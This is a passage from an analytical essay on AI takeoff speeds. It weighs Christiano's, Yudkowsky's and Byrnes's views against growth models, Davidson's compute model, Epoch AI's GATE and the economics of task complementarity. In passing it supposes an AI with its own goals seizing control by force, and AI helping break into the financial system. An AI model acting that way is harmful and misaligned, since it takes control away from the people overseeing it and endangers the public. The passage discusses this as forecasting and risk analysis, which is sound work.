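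Byrnes concedes that technologies with enormous profit potential rarely have sudden breakthroughs that somebody could have made years earlier. His exceptions include Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases, though suitcases aren't a strong example because few companies were spending billions on improving them. He also mentions the Riemann hypothesis, a mathematical problem that people had long failed to solve despite a $1 million prize, and points out that a solution can be simple in hindsight and still take a long time to find.

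A commenter on the essay objected that a weaker version of the new algorithm, possibly combined with language models, should still come first. The commenter expected that more than a year before anybody can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody with a far larger cluster should be able to train a less efficient system that automates large parts of AI research. This seems to me the best reply to Byrnes, because it uses his own claim that training will take little compute. If the final algorithm needs one card, a version 10,000 times less efficient needs 10,000 cards, which a large company can afford.

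Byrnes had already argued that something would have to hold back progress between the impressive stage and superintelligence, and he couldn't see what. The commenter answered that making the algorithm efficient would take years, as it did for language models. In a note added in July 2026, Byrnes wrote that people overstate this long series of improvements, and that it came from language models' reliance on data and computing power, which he said a brain-like system would not share.

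Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* considers how new a new paradigm would have to be by placing AI's discoveries on an evolutionary tree. The tree runs from neural networks in the 1950s through modern deep learning around 2010 to the transformer, the design behind language models, in 2017. This suggests that new systems could be more or less closely related to current ones. A system that branched off after 2017 could reuse most of what AI companies have built, while one that branched off before 2010 might share little besides the chips. The earlier a system branched off, the less we can learn about it from the earnings of language models.

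Takeoff from a completely separate branch of AI research would still be slow by Christiano's test if language models had already doubled world output in four years. Byrnes's argument therefore also requires language models to level off before then, and he expects them to remain ordinary productivity tools.

### Evidence that could separate the views

World output growing at its usual 3% can't settle the dispute, since Christiano, Yudkowsky and Byrnes all expect something like that until fairly close to takeoff. Smooth scores on AI tests can't settle it either. Yudkowsky said the decisive technology might produce no big jump on existing tasks, and then improve much faster on tasks few people were paying attention to. Revenue of $100 billion a year is compatible with all three views, although only Christiano's requires it.

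Revenue in the trillions would be much more informative. Christiano described a world in which companies invest trillions in AI and probably earn trillions from it. Yudkowsky called this "pretty darn prohibited" on his model. He also said that 10% annual growth, if it clearly came from widespread AI, would sound like the beginning of Christiano's forecast. Either such revenue or such growth before takeoff would be strong evidence against Yudkowsky's view, but would count against Byrnes's only if the money came from language models. A better test of Byrnes's view is whether a language model can found and grow a billion-dollar company without human help, which could happen well before AI transforms the economy.

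On the other side, Christiano suggested that machine learning might run into obstacles on the way to human level, or that a field where people were already trying hard might see a sudden jump. A programming tool that went from almost no sales to $100 billion a year within months would be a clear example of such a jump. Byrnes's scenario is harder to test, because he thinks the new algorithm could go from obscurity to superintelligence in a single training run. He allows that an early version might be profitable in a field such as robotics. Several years of gradual improvement in that field would count against his scenario.

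Another possible test is how quickly AI passes through the human range. Christiano expects AI to move slowly from worse than people to better than people on many tasks, and thinks Yudkowsky's view implies faster jumps. The commenter on Byrnes's essay noted that this transition took many years in chess and Go. Researchers can measure its speed one task at a time, long before takeoff, but Yudkowsky didn't commit to a specific prediction.

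The only question Yudkowsky and Christiano managed to bet on was how soon an AI would win the International Mathematical Olympiad. According to Astral Codex Ten, Yudkowsky thought an early win was slightly more likely than Christiano did. Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reported gold-medal scores in July 2025, which favours Yudkowsky a little. But an AI can become good at olympiad problems sooner than expected whether or not earlier systems made money.

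## Growth arithmetic when AI can substitute for workers

Even if every precursor makes money, growth in world output may barely speed up until the year of the explosion. How much warning we would see in economic data depends on how fast AI's output grows from its small starting point. A two-term model gives a first estimate.

### A two-part economy

Let *H* be the output that people produce and *A* the output that AI produces, so that world output is *H* + *A*. Economists call AI a perfect substitute for human workers in this case, because each can produce without the other and their outputs add up. Suppose that *H* stays constant and *A* grows by a factor of *g* every year.

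A year later, world output is *H* + *gA*. For it to have doubled, *H* + *gA* must equal 2(*H* + *A*). Taking *H* + 2*A* from both sides leaves (*g* − 2)*A* = *H*, so the first one-year doubling begins when

*A*/*H* = 1/(*g* − 2)

If AI's output triples every year, the first year in which world output doubles begins when AI produces as much as people do. If AI's output grows tenfold every year, that year begins when AI produces only an eighth as much as people do. If AI's output only doubles every year, world output never doubles within a year, because human output isn't growing.

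Christiano's test covers the four years before that point. AI's output was *A*/*g*⁴ at the start of that period, so world output grew by a factor of (*H* + *A*)/(*H* + *A*/*g*⁴) during it.

| Yearly growth factor of AI output (*g*) | AI output relative to human output when the doubling year begins | Growth in world output over the previous four years | Growth in the last of those years |
|---|---|---|---|
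| 2.5 | 200% | 185% | 67% |
| 3 | 100% | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 50% | 33% |
| 5 | 33% | 33% | 25% |
| 10 | 12.5% | 12.5% | 11% |

Takeoff in this model is therefore slow only if AI's output grows about threefold a year or less. If human output grows by 3% a year, it increases by almost 13% over four years, and the limit rises to a factor of about 3.2 a year.

A fast takeoff can still come with some warning. If human output is $118 trillion and *g* is 10, AI produces about $150 billion two years before the doubling year begins, $1.5 trillion one year before, and $15 trillion at the start. World output grows by about 1% in the first of those two years and 11% in the second. Christiano would lose by his 2018 test but win the looser bet he offered Yudkowsky, on 10% growth in a single year. If AI were producing only $100 billion when the doubling year began, its output would have to grow nearly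 1,200-fold during that year. Yudkowsky's research prototype and Byrnes's new algorithm are scenarios of roughly this kind.

The model's weak point is that *g* never changes. Suppose AI's output triples every year until it equals a tenth of human output, and then AI takes over its own research and *g* jumps to 20. World output, which grew by less than 10% in total over the previous four years, doubles within the next ten months. A forecast of a slow takeoff based on the threefold growth would have been wrong. Extrapolating from today's growth calls for the same caution. Anthropic's booked revenue for the first nine months of 2026 is over seven times its revenue for all of 2025, but one firm's sales aren't the output of all AI, and such a pace is easier to sustain from a small base.

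### Christiano's revised odds

Christiano set out the tripling case in a reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*. There he raised his probability of a fast takeoff from 30%, his estimate when he wrote his essay, to 40 to 50%. Almost all of that probability was on worlds close to the boundary. He gave less than 10% to abrupt scenarios, which he called "teleportation", and said that this figure had kept falling. Much of what he now counts as fast would therefore look a lot like a slow takeoff to people living through it. With a *g* of 4, for example, world output grows by a third in the year before the doubling begins.

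He thought that AI's output was already growing more than threefold a year, which would put the simple model on the fast side. But he listed several forces that he expected to slow takeoff down:

- People and AI will probably complement each other, so that together they produce more than *H* + *A*. He saw perhaps a 30% chance that one form of this, AI's difficulty with long tasks, would be enough to make takeoff clearly slow.
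- AI research also needs computers and large experiments, so doubling the number of researchers doesn't double the results.
- Rising investment drives part of the current growth, and it will be hard to keep multiplying once firms spend tens or hundreds of billions of dollars a year.

Other factors favour a faster takeoff. AI systems may be used overwhelmingly for AI research, where they would start to speed up progress once they matched millions of workers, long before they matched billions. *g* would then rise while *A* was still too small to be noticeable in world output. Christiano also pointed out that adding more AIs currently brings very little economic benefit, but each will eventually be worth at least as much as an extra worker. The value of AI could therefore grow faster than the computing power behind it.

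He concluded that takeoff would probably be fast by some measures of output and slow by others, depending on how they value AI research. He thought a fast takeoff fairly unlikely by a measure that credits research in advance with everything it will later make possible.

The two-term model doesn't by itself support his revenue yardstick, which treats earnings in the tens of trillions of dollars as a sign of a slow takeoff. If AI were producing $50 trillion when the doubling year began, *g* would be about 4.4, and world output would have grown by only 42% in the previous four years. The yardstick works only if there is complementarity or if revenue is well below the value created. A commenter replied that complementarity is low enough to ignore in practice, but agreed that a slow takeoff would be likely if that were wrong.

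### Davidson's model of takeoff

The two-term model takes the growth of AI's output as given. In a 2023 report published by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Tom Davidson tried to derive that growth from the resources used to build AI. The report's central quantity is *effective compute*, the number of calculations used to train a system multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. A method that needs half as many calculations for the same result doubles effective compute without any new chips.

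Davidson's median guess was that training an AI able to do all cognitive tasks would take 10³⁶ calculations using 2020 algorithms. The largest training run at the time had used about 3 × 10²⁴, roughly 300 billion times fewer. He guessed that training an AI able to do 20% of cognitive tasks would take a ten-thousandth of his estimate for all tasks.

The percentages weight each task by how much people earned from it in 2020. An AI "can readily" do a task if firms would profit from making the necessary changes to their work and could finish them within a year. By this definition, AI able to do 20% of tasks could add about $10 trillion a year to world output. Davidson got this figure by assuming that world output is $100 trillion and that half of it goes to labour, then taking a fifth of that half.

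Takeoff, on his definition, is the time from 20% to 100%. It equals the size of the gap divided by the speed at which developers cross it. His slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, give three cases, which count both in factors of ten:

| Case | Gap between 20% and 100% | Growth per year | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 1 factor of ten | 2 factors of ten | 0.5 years |
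| Median | 3.5 factors of ten | 1.3 factors of ten | about 3 years |
| Conservative | 8 factors of ten | 0.5 factors of ten | 16 years |

In the decade before Davidson's estimate, effective compute grew about tenfold a year. Half of that growth (in factors of ten) came from higher spending, which can't rise forever. Davidson expected spending to contribute less during takeoff and better algorithms to contribute more, because AI would help find them.

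The size of the gap is the least certain part. The full *Takeoff speeds report* considers how long a model has to work before its trainers can tell whether it did well. If one second is enough for the easiest jobs and the hardest need a year, the hardest could take 30 million times as much training, a gap of more than seven factors of ten. Practical difficulties suggest a much smaller gap. It's hard to automate 20% of a job whose parts all depend on each other, so firms might not be able to use AI for any of the job until it can nearly do the whole thing. If so, the profitability argument is in doubt, because the precursors would earn little until just before full automation.

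Davidson first estimated eight years by dividing a gap of four factors of ten by the rate of human progress alone. Modelling human investment more carefully raised the estimate to 12 years, and including AI's contribution to research and economic growth cut it to five. Running the model many times with different inputs gave a median of 2.9 years, with 10% of runs taking less than 0.8 years and 10% more than 12.5. The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model*, which accompanies the interactive version, gives a median of 3.6 years. Davidson's own forecast had a median of three years, with a 10% chance of less than 0.3 and a 10% chance of more than 20. He widened the range to allow for sudden jumps and for delays that the model omits.

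### From capability to impact

Those three years measure a takeoff in AI capability, but Davidson also simulated world output. In his slides, the median doubling time of output ten years before full automation is 21.1 years, or about 3% annual growth. It falls to 8.4 years (about 9%) five years before, 2.4 years (about 33%) two years before and 0.7 years (about 170%) one year before.

Growth of 9% five years ahead would be hard to miss, so the simulation supports Christiano's expectation of a visible run-up. But it still seems to narrowly fail his 2018 test. If each figure is the growth rate at that date and growth rises smoothly between dates, world output grows by roughly 75 to 85% in the four years before the first one-year doubling. This estimate is rough because the medians for different dates may come from different runs.

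Davidson also restated Christiano's test as the ratio of each doubling time of world output to the next. If output doubles in eight years and then in two, the ratio is four, which is Christiano's threshold. Davidson expected a couple of ratios of three or four, followed by ratios slightly below two, and put the chance of at least one ratio above eight at more than 20%. The doublings between 1100 and 1913 had ratios of two to three, and none since has reached two.

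All of these figures assume that firms deploy AI as soon as it is good enough. Davidson warned that impact takeoff could be slower or faster than capability takeoff. Regulators might keep very capable systems out of most industries for decades and then relax the limits gradually, spreading the economic effects over a long time. Or deployment lag might shrink as systems improve, so that the effects of several generations of AI arrive almost together. In the extreme case, regulation prevents nearly all economic effects until an AI with its own goals takes control by force.

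Physical limits can also keep economic output from rising as fast as AI capability. In Davidson's model, an unlimited supply of AI thinking raises world output only about fourfold if factories, equipment and technology stay as they are. He therefore trusted his capability forecasts more than his economic ones, and thought that output lags capability and may rise only after dangerous abilities exist.

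### GATE

In March 2025 the research group Epoch AI released a more detailed economic model, the Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model (*GATE*, 2025). The first of its three modules turns investment into effective compute, the second turns that compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automated tasks into output, part of which is reinvested in AI.

Unlike the two-term model, GATE makes tasks complementary, so the tasks that only people can do limit how much the others can add to output. The elasticity of substitution measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and when it is below 1, the scarce tasks largely determine output. GATE's default setting corresponds to an elasticity of about 0.6, while the two-term model's is infinite.

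According to Epoch AI's documentation, full automation takes 10³⁶·⁵ calculations by default, about 11 factors of ten more than the largest training run at the start of 2025. Automation proceeds evenly over the last 55% of that gap, or about six factors of ten, compared with Davidson's best guess of four.

Growth nevertheless speeds up long before full automation. In the default runs of Potlogea and Ho's *AI and explosive growth redux* (2025), world output may grow by more than 20% a year once AI can do 30% of tasks. Growth above 30% requires AI that can do 50 to 70% of tasks. They also ran the model assuming that developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and workers displaced by AI never move to other tasks. Even then, growth was 12% a year when AI could do 40% of tasks.

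A post announcing Epoch AI's *GATE* model (2025) gives growth of two to 20 times the usual 3% a year during automation, spread over roughly a decade. Even the top of that range, 60% a year, is too slow for output to double in one year. If growth climbs through 20% and 30% over several years and stays below 60%, output doubles within four years before any one-year doubling, and takeoff is slow.

But the default run also had world output growing by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho themselves called extremely unlikely. *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode about the paper, expressed similar disbelief. The model also allocates about $25 trillion to AI in 2025, roughly a quarter of world output, and the obstacles to research and investment reduce that share only to about 15%. Potlogea and Ho compared the $25 trillion with the $500 billion that OpenAI and its partners had announced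 for data centres, and could not identify the reason for the difference.

That difference matters for Christiano's third premise, that investors pay for profitable precursors as soon as they can. If GATE is roughly right about the returns, investors are passing up an enormous opportunity, so the premise is weak. If investors are right to spend less, GATE overstates the returns, and its early growth is weaker evidence for a slow takeoff.

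### Assumptions behind the results

GATE can't test the premise directly because it has no firms. An imaginary planner chooses all investment to maximise people's consumption over time, and in the default version knows in advance that AI will eventually do everything. Nobody sets a price, loses customers to a rival or keeps a system secret. The model can show that a precursor would add to output if people used it, but not that its owner would make money.

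Both Davidson's model and GATE also assume that ability rises smoothly with effective compute, which rules out the sudden jump from a new idea that Yudkowsky expects and the switch to a different kind of algorithm that Byrnes expects. They do show that takeoff can be fast without any jump. Davidson's model produced a takeoff of three years, and of less than one year in some runs.

GATE also lets AI replace people in physical work without robots, which exaggerates growth. It leaves out all progress in technologies other than AI, which understates growth. The list of tasks is fixed, so people never find new kinds of work. Neither model includes the supply of training data.

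Nobody has measured the most important inputs. GATE's estimate of the calculations needed for full automation comes from comparisons with the human brain and evolution. The documentation gives a range of 10³³ to 10⁴¹, a hundred-million-fold difference. Epoch AI advises against reading the results as precise forecasts. About a year after the release, Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* noted that GATE has more than forty parameters and that its optional additions can make the simulation especially unstable.

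## Task complementarity and value that arrives late

The two-term model adds AI's output to people's, but much real production doesn't work that way. A house needs foundations, wiring and a roof, so a builder who gets free wiring can't put up twice as many houses with the same roofers. Economists call such tasks complements, and the slow ones *weak links*.

Christiano's second premise, that a slightly worse system is nearly as useful, may not hold if the economy has weak links, meaning tasks that limit output however well the other tasks are done. AI that can do 90% of the economy's work may add little until it can do the other 10%. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, thinks weak links are the main reason many economists forecast modest effects from AI while AI companies forecast enormous ones.

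### The constant-elasticity formula

Economists usually describe complementarity with the constant-elasticity production function. Suppose the economy consists of many equally important tasks, and *y* is the amount of each task that gets done. Output is

*Y* = [average of *y*^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

where σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula raises each amount to a power, averages the results and then undoes the power. When σ is 0.5, the power is −1, so output is 1 divided by the average of 1/*y*.

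Let *y* start at 1 for every task, so that output is also 1. AI then takes over a share *f* of the tasks and does *m* times as much of each as people did, while everyone else carries on as before. The average of 1/*y* becomes *f*/*m* + 1 − *f*, and output is

*Y* = 1/(*f*/*m* + 1 − *f*)

If AI does half the tasks and *m* is 10, output rises to about 1.8 times its original level. Raising *m* to 10,000 makes the AI a thousand times more productive but only brings output to about 2 times the original, a further 10%, because the half that people still do limits the total. If AI does 99% of tasks and *m* is very large, output rises to about 100 times its original level. Half of that comes from the last percentage point, since output would reach only about 50 times the original if AI did 98%.

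An elasticity of 1 removes the ceiling, because output is then *m*^*f*, which grows without limit as *m* grows, even if AI does only 1% of tasks. The table compares elasticities when AI does half the tasks and nobody changes jobs. The last row uses the two-term model's assumption that tasks are perfect substitutes.

| Elasticity | Output at *m* = 10 | Output at *m* = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.34 | 1.35 |
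| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 100 |
| Infinite | 5.5 | 5,000 |

### Freed workers

These figures assume that the people whose tasks AI took over now produce nothing. If they instead spread evenly over the remaining tasks, each of those tasks gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many workers. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a very large *m*, output then rises to 1/(1 − *f*)² instead of 1/(1 − *f*).

| Share of tasks AI does | Limit if workers stay | Limit if workers move |
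|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 4 |
| 90% | 10 | 100 |
| 99% | 100 | 10,000 |

Moving workers to the remaining tasks multiplies the limit by 1/(1 − *f*) at any elasticity, so it matters most when few tasks remain. The right-hand column is very optimistic, since it assumes, for example, that accountants become fully competent electricians. In *GATE*, the tightness of the bottleneck depends mainly on the elasticity and how quickly people change tasks.

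The column also assumes unlimited machines, but automating the last task is worth a great deal only if there are enough machines to do all the tasks. If *m* is only 10, automating 99% of tasks raises output about tenfold, wherever the workers go. Similarly, in an example from *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), full automation only doubles output when the economy has as much capital as labour, measured by what each can produce, but raises it elevenfold when there is ten times as much capital.

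### Evidence for weak links

The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti give the fullest case for a low elasticity in *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (2026), where they use 0.3. Studies of how easily firms substitute machines for workers give averages or ranges between 0.3 and 0.7. Jones and Tonetti treat those as upper limits because firms in the data could also change which tasks they automate. They also cite the share of US business income that goes to the owners of computers and related equipment, which rose from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0%, although computing power grew enormously. If computing substituted easily for everything else, its share should have risen.

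This is good evidence that past computers complemented other inputs. It is weaker evidence about AI that can do whole jobs, because those computers could not switch to the scarce tasks when the tasks they usually did became cheap.

With an elasticity of 0.3, even infinite productivity on some tasks raises output only modestly. Software makes up about 2% of US output. If AI did all of that work with infinite productivity, output would rise by less than 1% at an elasticity of 0.3, about 2% at 0.5, and 6% at 0.75. Jones and Tonetti then let AI do all cognitive work, which they take to be a third of the economy. Output rises by a little under 20% at 0.3 and by 50% at 0.5, and it more than triples at 0.75.

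These calculations assume that nobody changes jobs. If the displaced cognitive workers, whom Jones and Tonetti assume to be half the workforce, moved into the remaining work and were equally good at it, output would rise by about 48% at an elasticity of 0.3 and double at 0.5. Even a 48% gain would be worth over $50 trillion a year worldwide if other countries were like the United States. An AI that could do all cognitive work would therefore be extremely valuable, though much less valuable than its abilities suggest.

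Growth over time depends on how fast the set of automated tasks expands. Aghion, Jones and Jones (2019), whose model Jones and Tonetti extend, found that bottlenecks can restrain growth, but that growth can still explode if AI takes over every task in both production and research. The 2019 model holds the productivity of people and machines constant at each task and automates tasks on a fixed schedule. In Jones and Tonetti's model, machines improve, and the new ideas that automation makes possible speed up further automation.

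They simulate two futures. If automation continues at its pace in the whole US private economy since 1950, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be at constant growth. If machines improve everywhere as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth is about 6% in 2030 and nearly 10% in 2040. Income then becomes infinite just before 2060, unless some tasks always need people. The second future would almost certainly be a slow takeoff by Christiano's test, since growth takes nearly two decades to climb from 10% to the explosion.

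The results rest on uncertain measurements. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool which tasks firms had automated in each period, an exercise they call "heroic". Their central estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, that minimum falls to 0.1 points. The computer-industry scenario also begins with growth of 4.2% in 2020, about twice the actual rate.

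Bayesian Investor's *Weak Links and Limits to Economic Growth* (2026), a blog post written after hearing Jones speak, gives 13% growth by 2040 for the fastest scenario, a figure probably taken from a later draft. Bayesian Investor expects at least 30% by then, mainly because he thinks automation will happen sooner than Jones allows. Much of this disagreement is about how fast AI will improve, so new estimates of the elasticity would not settle it.

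### Weak links inside a job

Complementarity can also stop an individual firm from buying a precursor. The economist Michael Kremer described the extreme case in 1993 and named it after the faulty O-ring seal that destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. In his model, the qualities of all the steps multiply, so one failed step ruins the product.

*O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) applies this to a worker who divides a fixed amount of time among several tasks. When a machine takes over one task, the worker has more time for the others and does them better. Imas explains the model in detail in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, taking the quality of each task to be proportional to the time the worker spends on it.

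Suppose a job has four tasks and produces $100 of output a day, and machines can match the worker's present quality. If a machine does one task, the worker has a third more time for each of the other three, and output rises to (4/3)³ × $100, or $237, a gain of $137. If machines do two tasks, the worker has twice as much time for each of the other two, and output rises to 2² × $100, or $400, a gain of $300.

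The firm rents no machines if each costs $151 a day per task, but rents two at once if the price falls to $149. Gans and Goldfarb conclude that firms may have to adopt automation in bundles even when the technology improves smoothly. The example exaggerates the effect, since few people do a task twice as well in twice the time, but the same reasoning applies to smaller gains.

The last task is especially hard to automate. In this example, once the other three tasks are automated, the worker spends all day on the fourth. A machine that takes it over has to be four times as good at it as the worker was when splitting the day among all four, or output falls. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that if AI automates 90% of a job, everyone does the other 10%. Gans thinks the remaining work can become more valuable, but that firms may need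 fewer people if customers don't want more of the product.

Imas points out that firms nevertheless have the strongest incentive to automate that last task. A $10 million system that takes over one of 20 tasks still leaves the firm paying a worker, while one that takes over the last task eliminates the wage. A commenter on his essay inferred that workers in such jobs would become more and more valuable until machines could do everything, and that firms would then replace them almost overnight.

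Learning can produce a similar delay. *Workflows and Automation*, a working paper, considers people who get better at one task by doing a related one. A radiologist might keep reading routine scans because the practice helps with difficult ones, even if software could read the routine scans for free. Automating the first few tasks in a group of related tasks adds little or nothing to output, and automating the rest adds more.

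These are plausible reasons for a precursor to earn less than the share of tasks it can do would suggest, but they don't show that precursors as a whole would earn little. Jobs differ in how many tasks they have and which are hardest, so AI should reach their thresholds at different times, unless a single missing ability blocks many jobs at once. If most office jobs need someone to manage a project for months without supervision, the first AI able to do that could suddenly become useful in all of them.

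### Low revenue from valuable AI

A precursor can also raise output greatly while its sellers earn little. In the earlier case, AI does half of all tasks, the elasticity is 0.5 and nobody changes jobs. World output starts at $118 trillion, half of which pays for the tasks AI takes over. Suppose competing companies sell the AI's work for what one more unit is worth to the buyer. With *m* at 10, world output reaches about $215 trillion, and the sellers earn about $20 trillion of it. With *m* at 10,000, output reaches $236 trillion, but the sellers earn only about $24 billion, less than Anthropic booked in the first nine months of 2026.

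The better AI earns less because it produces so much output in its own tasks that an extra unit is worth almost nothing. Workers in the remaining tasks get nearly all the benefit. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, too, early automation almost exclusively benefits labour, and the returns to capital are tiny until much more of the economy is automated.

A company with no competitors could avoid this by selling less at a higher price, so the example doesn't show that AI companies will be poor. But it weakens two parts of Christiano's case. Revenue could stay far below his tens of trillions of dollars even after world output had doubled, and investors who foresaw the price falling would have less reason to fund the precursor. Low revenue would be easier to interpret alongside prices and the number of companies selling similar systems.

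### Weak AI that helps people

Christiano listed complementarity among the forces that slow takeoff down, because people can do whatever a weak AI can't. The AI in the earlier example could produce nothing by itself, since half the necessary tasks would go undone, but it doubled world output when combined with people.

The economist David Autor made a similar point about earlier machines, in a passage that *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes. He argued that most work needs several kinds of input, so improving one almost necessarily raises the value of the others. By this reasoning, AI and the people who work with it make each other more valuable.

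The growth arithmetic changes considerably. Economists reserve the word "complements" for elasticities below 1, but Christiano means any case where people and AI together produce more than the sum of their separate outputs. If *A* is what AI could produce alone, *H* is what people could produce alone, and the elasticity between them is 2, output is

(√*A* + √*H*)² = *A* + *H* + 2√(*AH*)

With modest complementarity, an AI workforce that could produce 1% as much as people do would raise world output by 21%, compared with 1% in the two-term model, which has no complementarity. If *A* grows tenfold every year, world output grows by about 52% in the four years before its first one-year doubling begins, compared with 12.5% in the two-term model. Takeoff is slow as long as *A* grows by a factor of about 5.6 a year or less, whereas the two-term model's limit is 3. This supports Christiano's claim,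 in his reply to *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast*, that even modest complementarity slows takeoff significantly.

Christiano gave the example of task length. If AI does hour-long tasks well but fails at a month-long project, a person can divide the project into hour-long tasks and check the results. He also acknowledged the opposing argument, that full automation may have big advantages over people working with AI and leave little complementarity.

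The commenter who thought complementarity was negligible relied on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering about programs that can be only partly sped up. Its formula is the same 1/(*f*/*m* + 1 − *f*), with *f* as the part of the program that speeds up. If a person has to check everything an AI writes and checking takes half the original time, the pair can never work more than twice as fast as the person did alone, so firms would gain far more by removing the person.

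This is a strong argument that most of the eventual gains come from full automation, but it doesn't make the earlier gains negligible. Doubling one programmer's speed is a small gain compared with replacing the programmer with 10,000 AIs, but partial gains that doubled world output in four years would still meet Christiano's test. The commenter can dismiss complementarity for that test only if the period of human-AI teamwork is very short or confined to a few industries.

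### The basket of goods

World output is a sum of very different things, and statisticians have to choose how much weight to give each one. Suppose people spend half their money on goods that AI can make and half on goods that it can't. If AI makes the first half ten times cheaper, the original basket costs 55% as much, so the same money buys 1.8 times as many baskets. If AI makes that half 10,000 times cheaper, the same money buys 2 times as many. These figures match those for an elasticity of 0.5, and they differ by only 10%.

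The two worlds would be very different, since goods 10,000 times cheaper might include scientific analysis, software and weapon designs. A test based on world output would barely distinguish them, although only the second has AI of almost unlimited use in making half of what people buy. If statisticians updated the basket each year and people kept spending half their money on each kind of good, measured output would rise 3.2-fold in the first world and 100-fold in the second. Statisticians do update the basket, but the cheap goods count for less if people spend a smaller share of their money on them, as they have on computers.

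A commenter on *Heretical thoughts on AI*, a forum post about AI's likely economic effects, applied the distinction between capability and impact to task complementarity. By that reasoning, someone who becomes convinced that weak links are severe should expect less economic warning, but has no more reason to expect a sudden jump in capability.

AI could become dangerous before it has much effect on the economy. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, argues that weak links delay the benefits of AI but may make the risks arrive sooner. AI has to do nearly all the tasks in the chain to accelerate growth, while an attacker has to damage only one. An AI that excelled only at software could help somebody break into the financial system long before it raised growth.

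### When complementarity breaks the argument

The profitability argument still holds if AI takes over tasks one after another. Suppose AI automates 10% of the original tasks each year with a very large *m*, the elasticity is 0.5, and nobody changes jobs. Output grows by 11% in the first year, 25% in the sixth and 50% in the eighth, and doubles in the ninth. Output triples in the four years before that doubling, so takeoff is slow.

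The result doesn't depend on the 10%. At this elasticity, takeoff is slow whenever automation proceeds at a steady pace and takes at least four years from the first task to the last, or about five if freed workers move to the remaining tasks. Profits come later than with easy substitution, but still before the explosion. At an elasticity of 0.3, if workers don't move, output rises by only about 85% in the four years before the first one-year doubling, so takeoff is narrowly fast, though it is slow if they do.

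There is also an economic reason to expect steady progress through the weak links. The scarcest tasks have the highest prices, so investors have the most to gain from automating them. In the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), AI improves at each task by learning from data, and capital goes disproportionately to the tasks with the least data. The model's economy eventually automates every task, even when tasks are complements. But that result is about the very long run, and it doesn't show whether the last tasks take five years or fifty.

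Bottlenecks also limit the size of an increase in output more directly than its speed. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, a review of arguments on both sides, note that most bottleneck arguments still allow a large one-time gain, so growth would be very fast if automation happened quickly. They define explosive growth as world output rising 30% above its previous peak within a year. Automating half of all tasks, which doubles output if the elasticity of substitution between tasks is 0.5, would reach that rate if it took about two and a half years. They put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even.

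Complementarity does defeat the argument if AI becomes able to do all the remaining tasks together. Suppose AI automates 5% of tasks a year for ten years, then gains one ability that lets it do the other half at once. At an elasticity of 0.5, and if workers don't move between tasks, output grows by 40% in the four years before the jump and by 10% in the last of them. Takeoff is fast, but people would have noticed the earlier growth. They would have noticed much less if lacking that ability had also kept firms from using AI in most jobs. Growth after the jump could be rapid, because AI would no longer need people, so companies could raise output by building more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu calculate that growth would exceed 30% a year if an AI equal to an average worker cost $15,000 to build and the economy invested a fifth of its output.

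AI may never do some tasks. Jones and Tonetti mention comforting a patient with dementia through a confused night, running a kindergarten class and playing professional sport. If people always do 5% of tasks and AI does the rest with infinite productivity, output eventually rises to 3.6 times its starting level at an elasticity of 0.3, or 20 times at 0.5, not counting people's own improvement. Growth then slows to the rate at which people get better at those tasks. World output might never double in a year, so Christiano's test might never give a result.

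AI research, however, doesn't depend on work like kindergarten teaching, so AI might replace researchers before it affects the physical economy, a case Christiano called unlikely but coherent. Jones and Tonetti's simulations can't test this possibility because their model uses the economy's general output to produce new ideas, so research never becomes automatic ahead of everything else. They cite work by the economist Benjamin Jones (2025) suggesting that research has its own bottlenecks. If those are as tight as the bottlenecks in the wider economy, AI research should also speed up gradually, and the profitable period could be long. If they are much looser, the weak links in the rest of the economy would mainly delay the economic warning of an intelligence explosion.

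## Evidence from earlier technologies

In a 2021 exchange with Yudkowsky, Christiano said he expected AI to develop like computers, aeroplanes, cars, trains, solar panels and nearly everything else, whereas Yudkowsky seemed to expect something like nuclear weapons. Yudkowsky replied that he expected AI to differ from all of these, since otherwise he would be no more worried about it than about them.

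Steam and electricity fit well with the profitability argument's claim that people sell weaker versions of a technology before the version that matters most, but they fit badly with its separate claim that those weaker versions visibly raise output.

### How often technologies jump

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) covers 38 technological trends in 21 areas, from ship size to chess programs. The researchers looked for inventions that might have caused a sudden jump, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, and offered a bounty for suggestions. They then chose something to measure, such as the pounds of cotton one person could clean in a day, and collected historical records of it.

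They measured each jump in years of earlier progress. If a record stood at 600 units five years ago and had been rising by two units a year, an invention that raises it to 800 now has delivered 100 years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. They called a jump large if it was at least 100 years, and robust if the new record was clearly outside any plausible continuation of the trend.

They found large jumps in 15 of the 38 trends, but many of these trends were noisy or short. Only ten events caused jumps that were both large and robust. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, lists them:

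- the Pyramid of Djoser
- the steamship *Great Eastern*
- the first two working telegraph cables across the Atlantic
- the Paris Gun, a German artillery piece of the First World War
- the first non-stop transatlantic flight
- the George Washington Bridge
- the atomic bomb
- the first intercontinental missile
- a superconductor that works at above 90 kelvin

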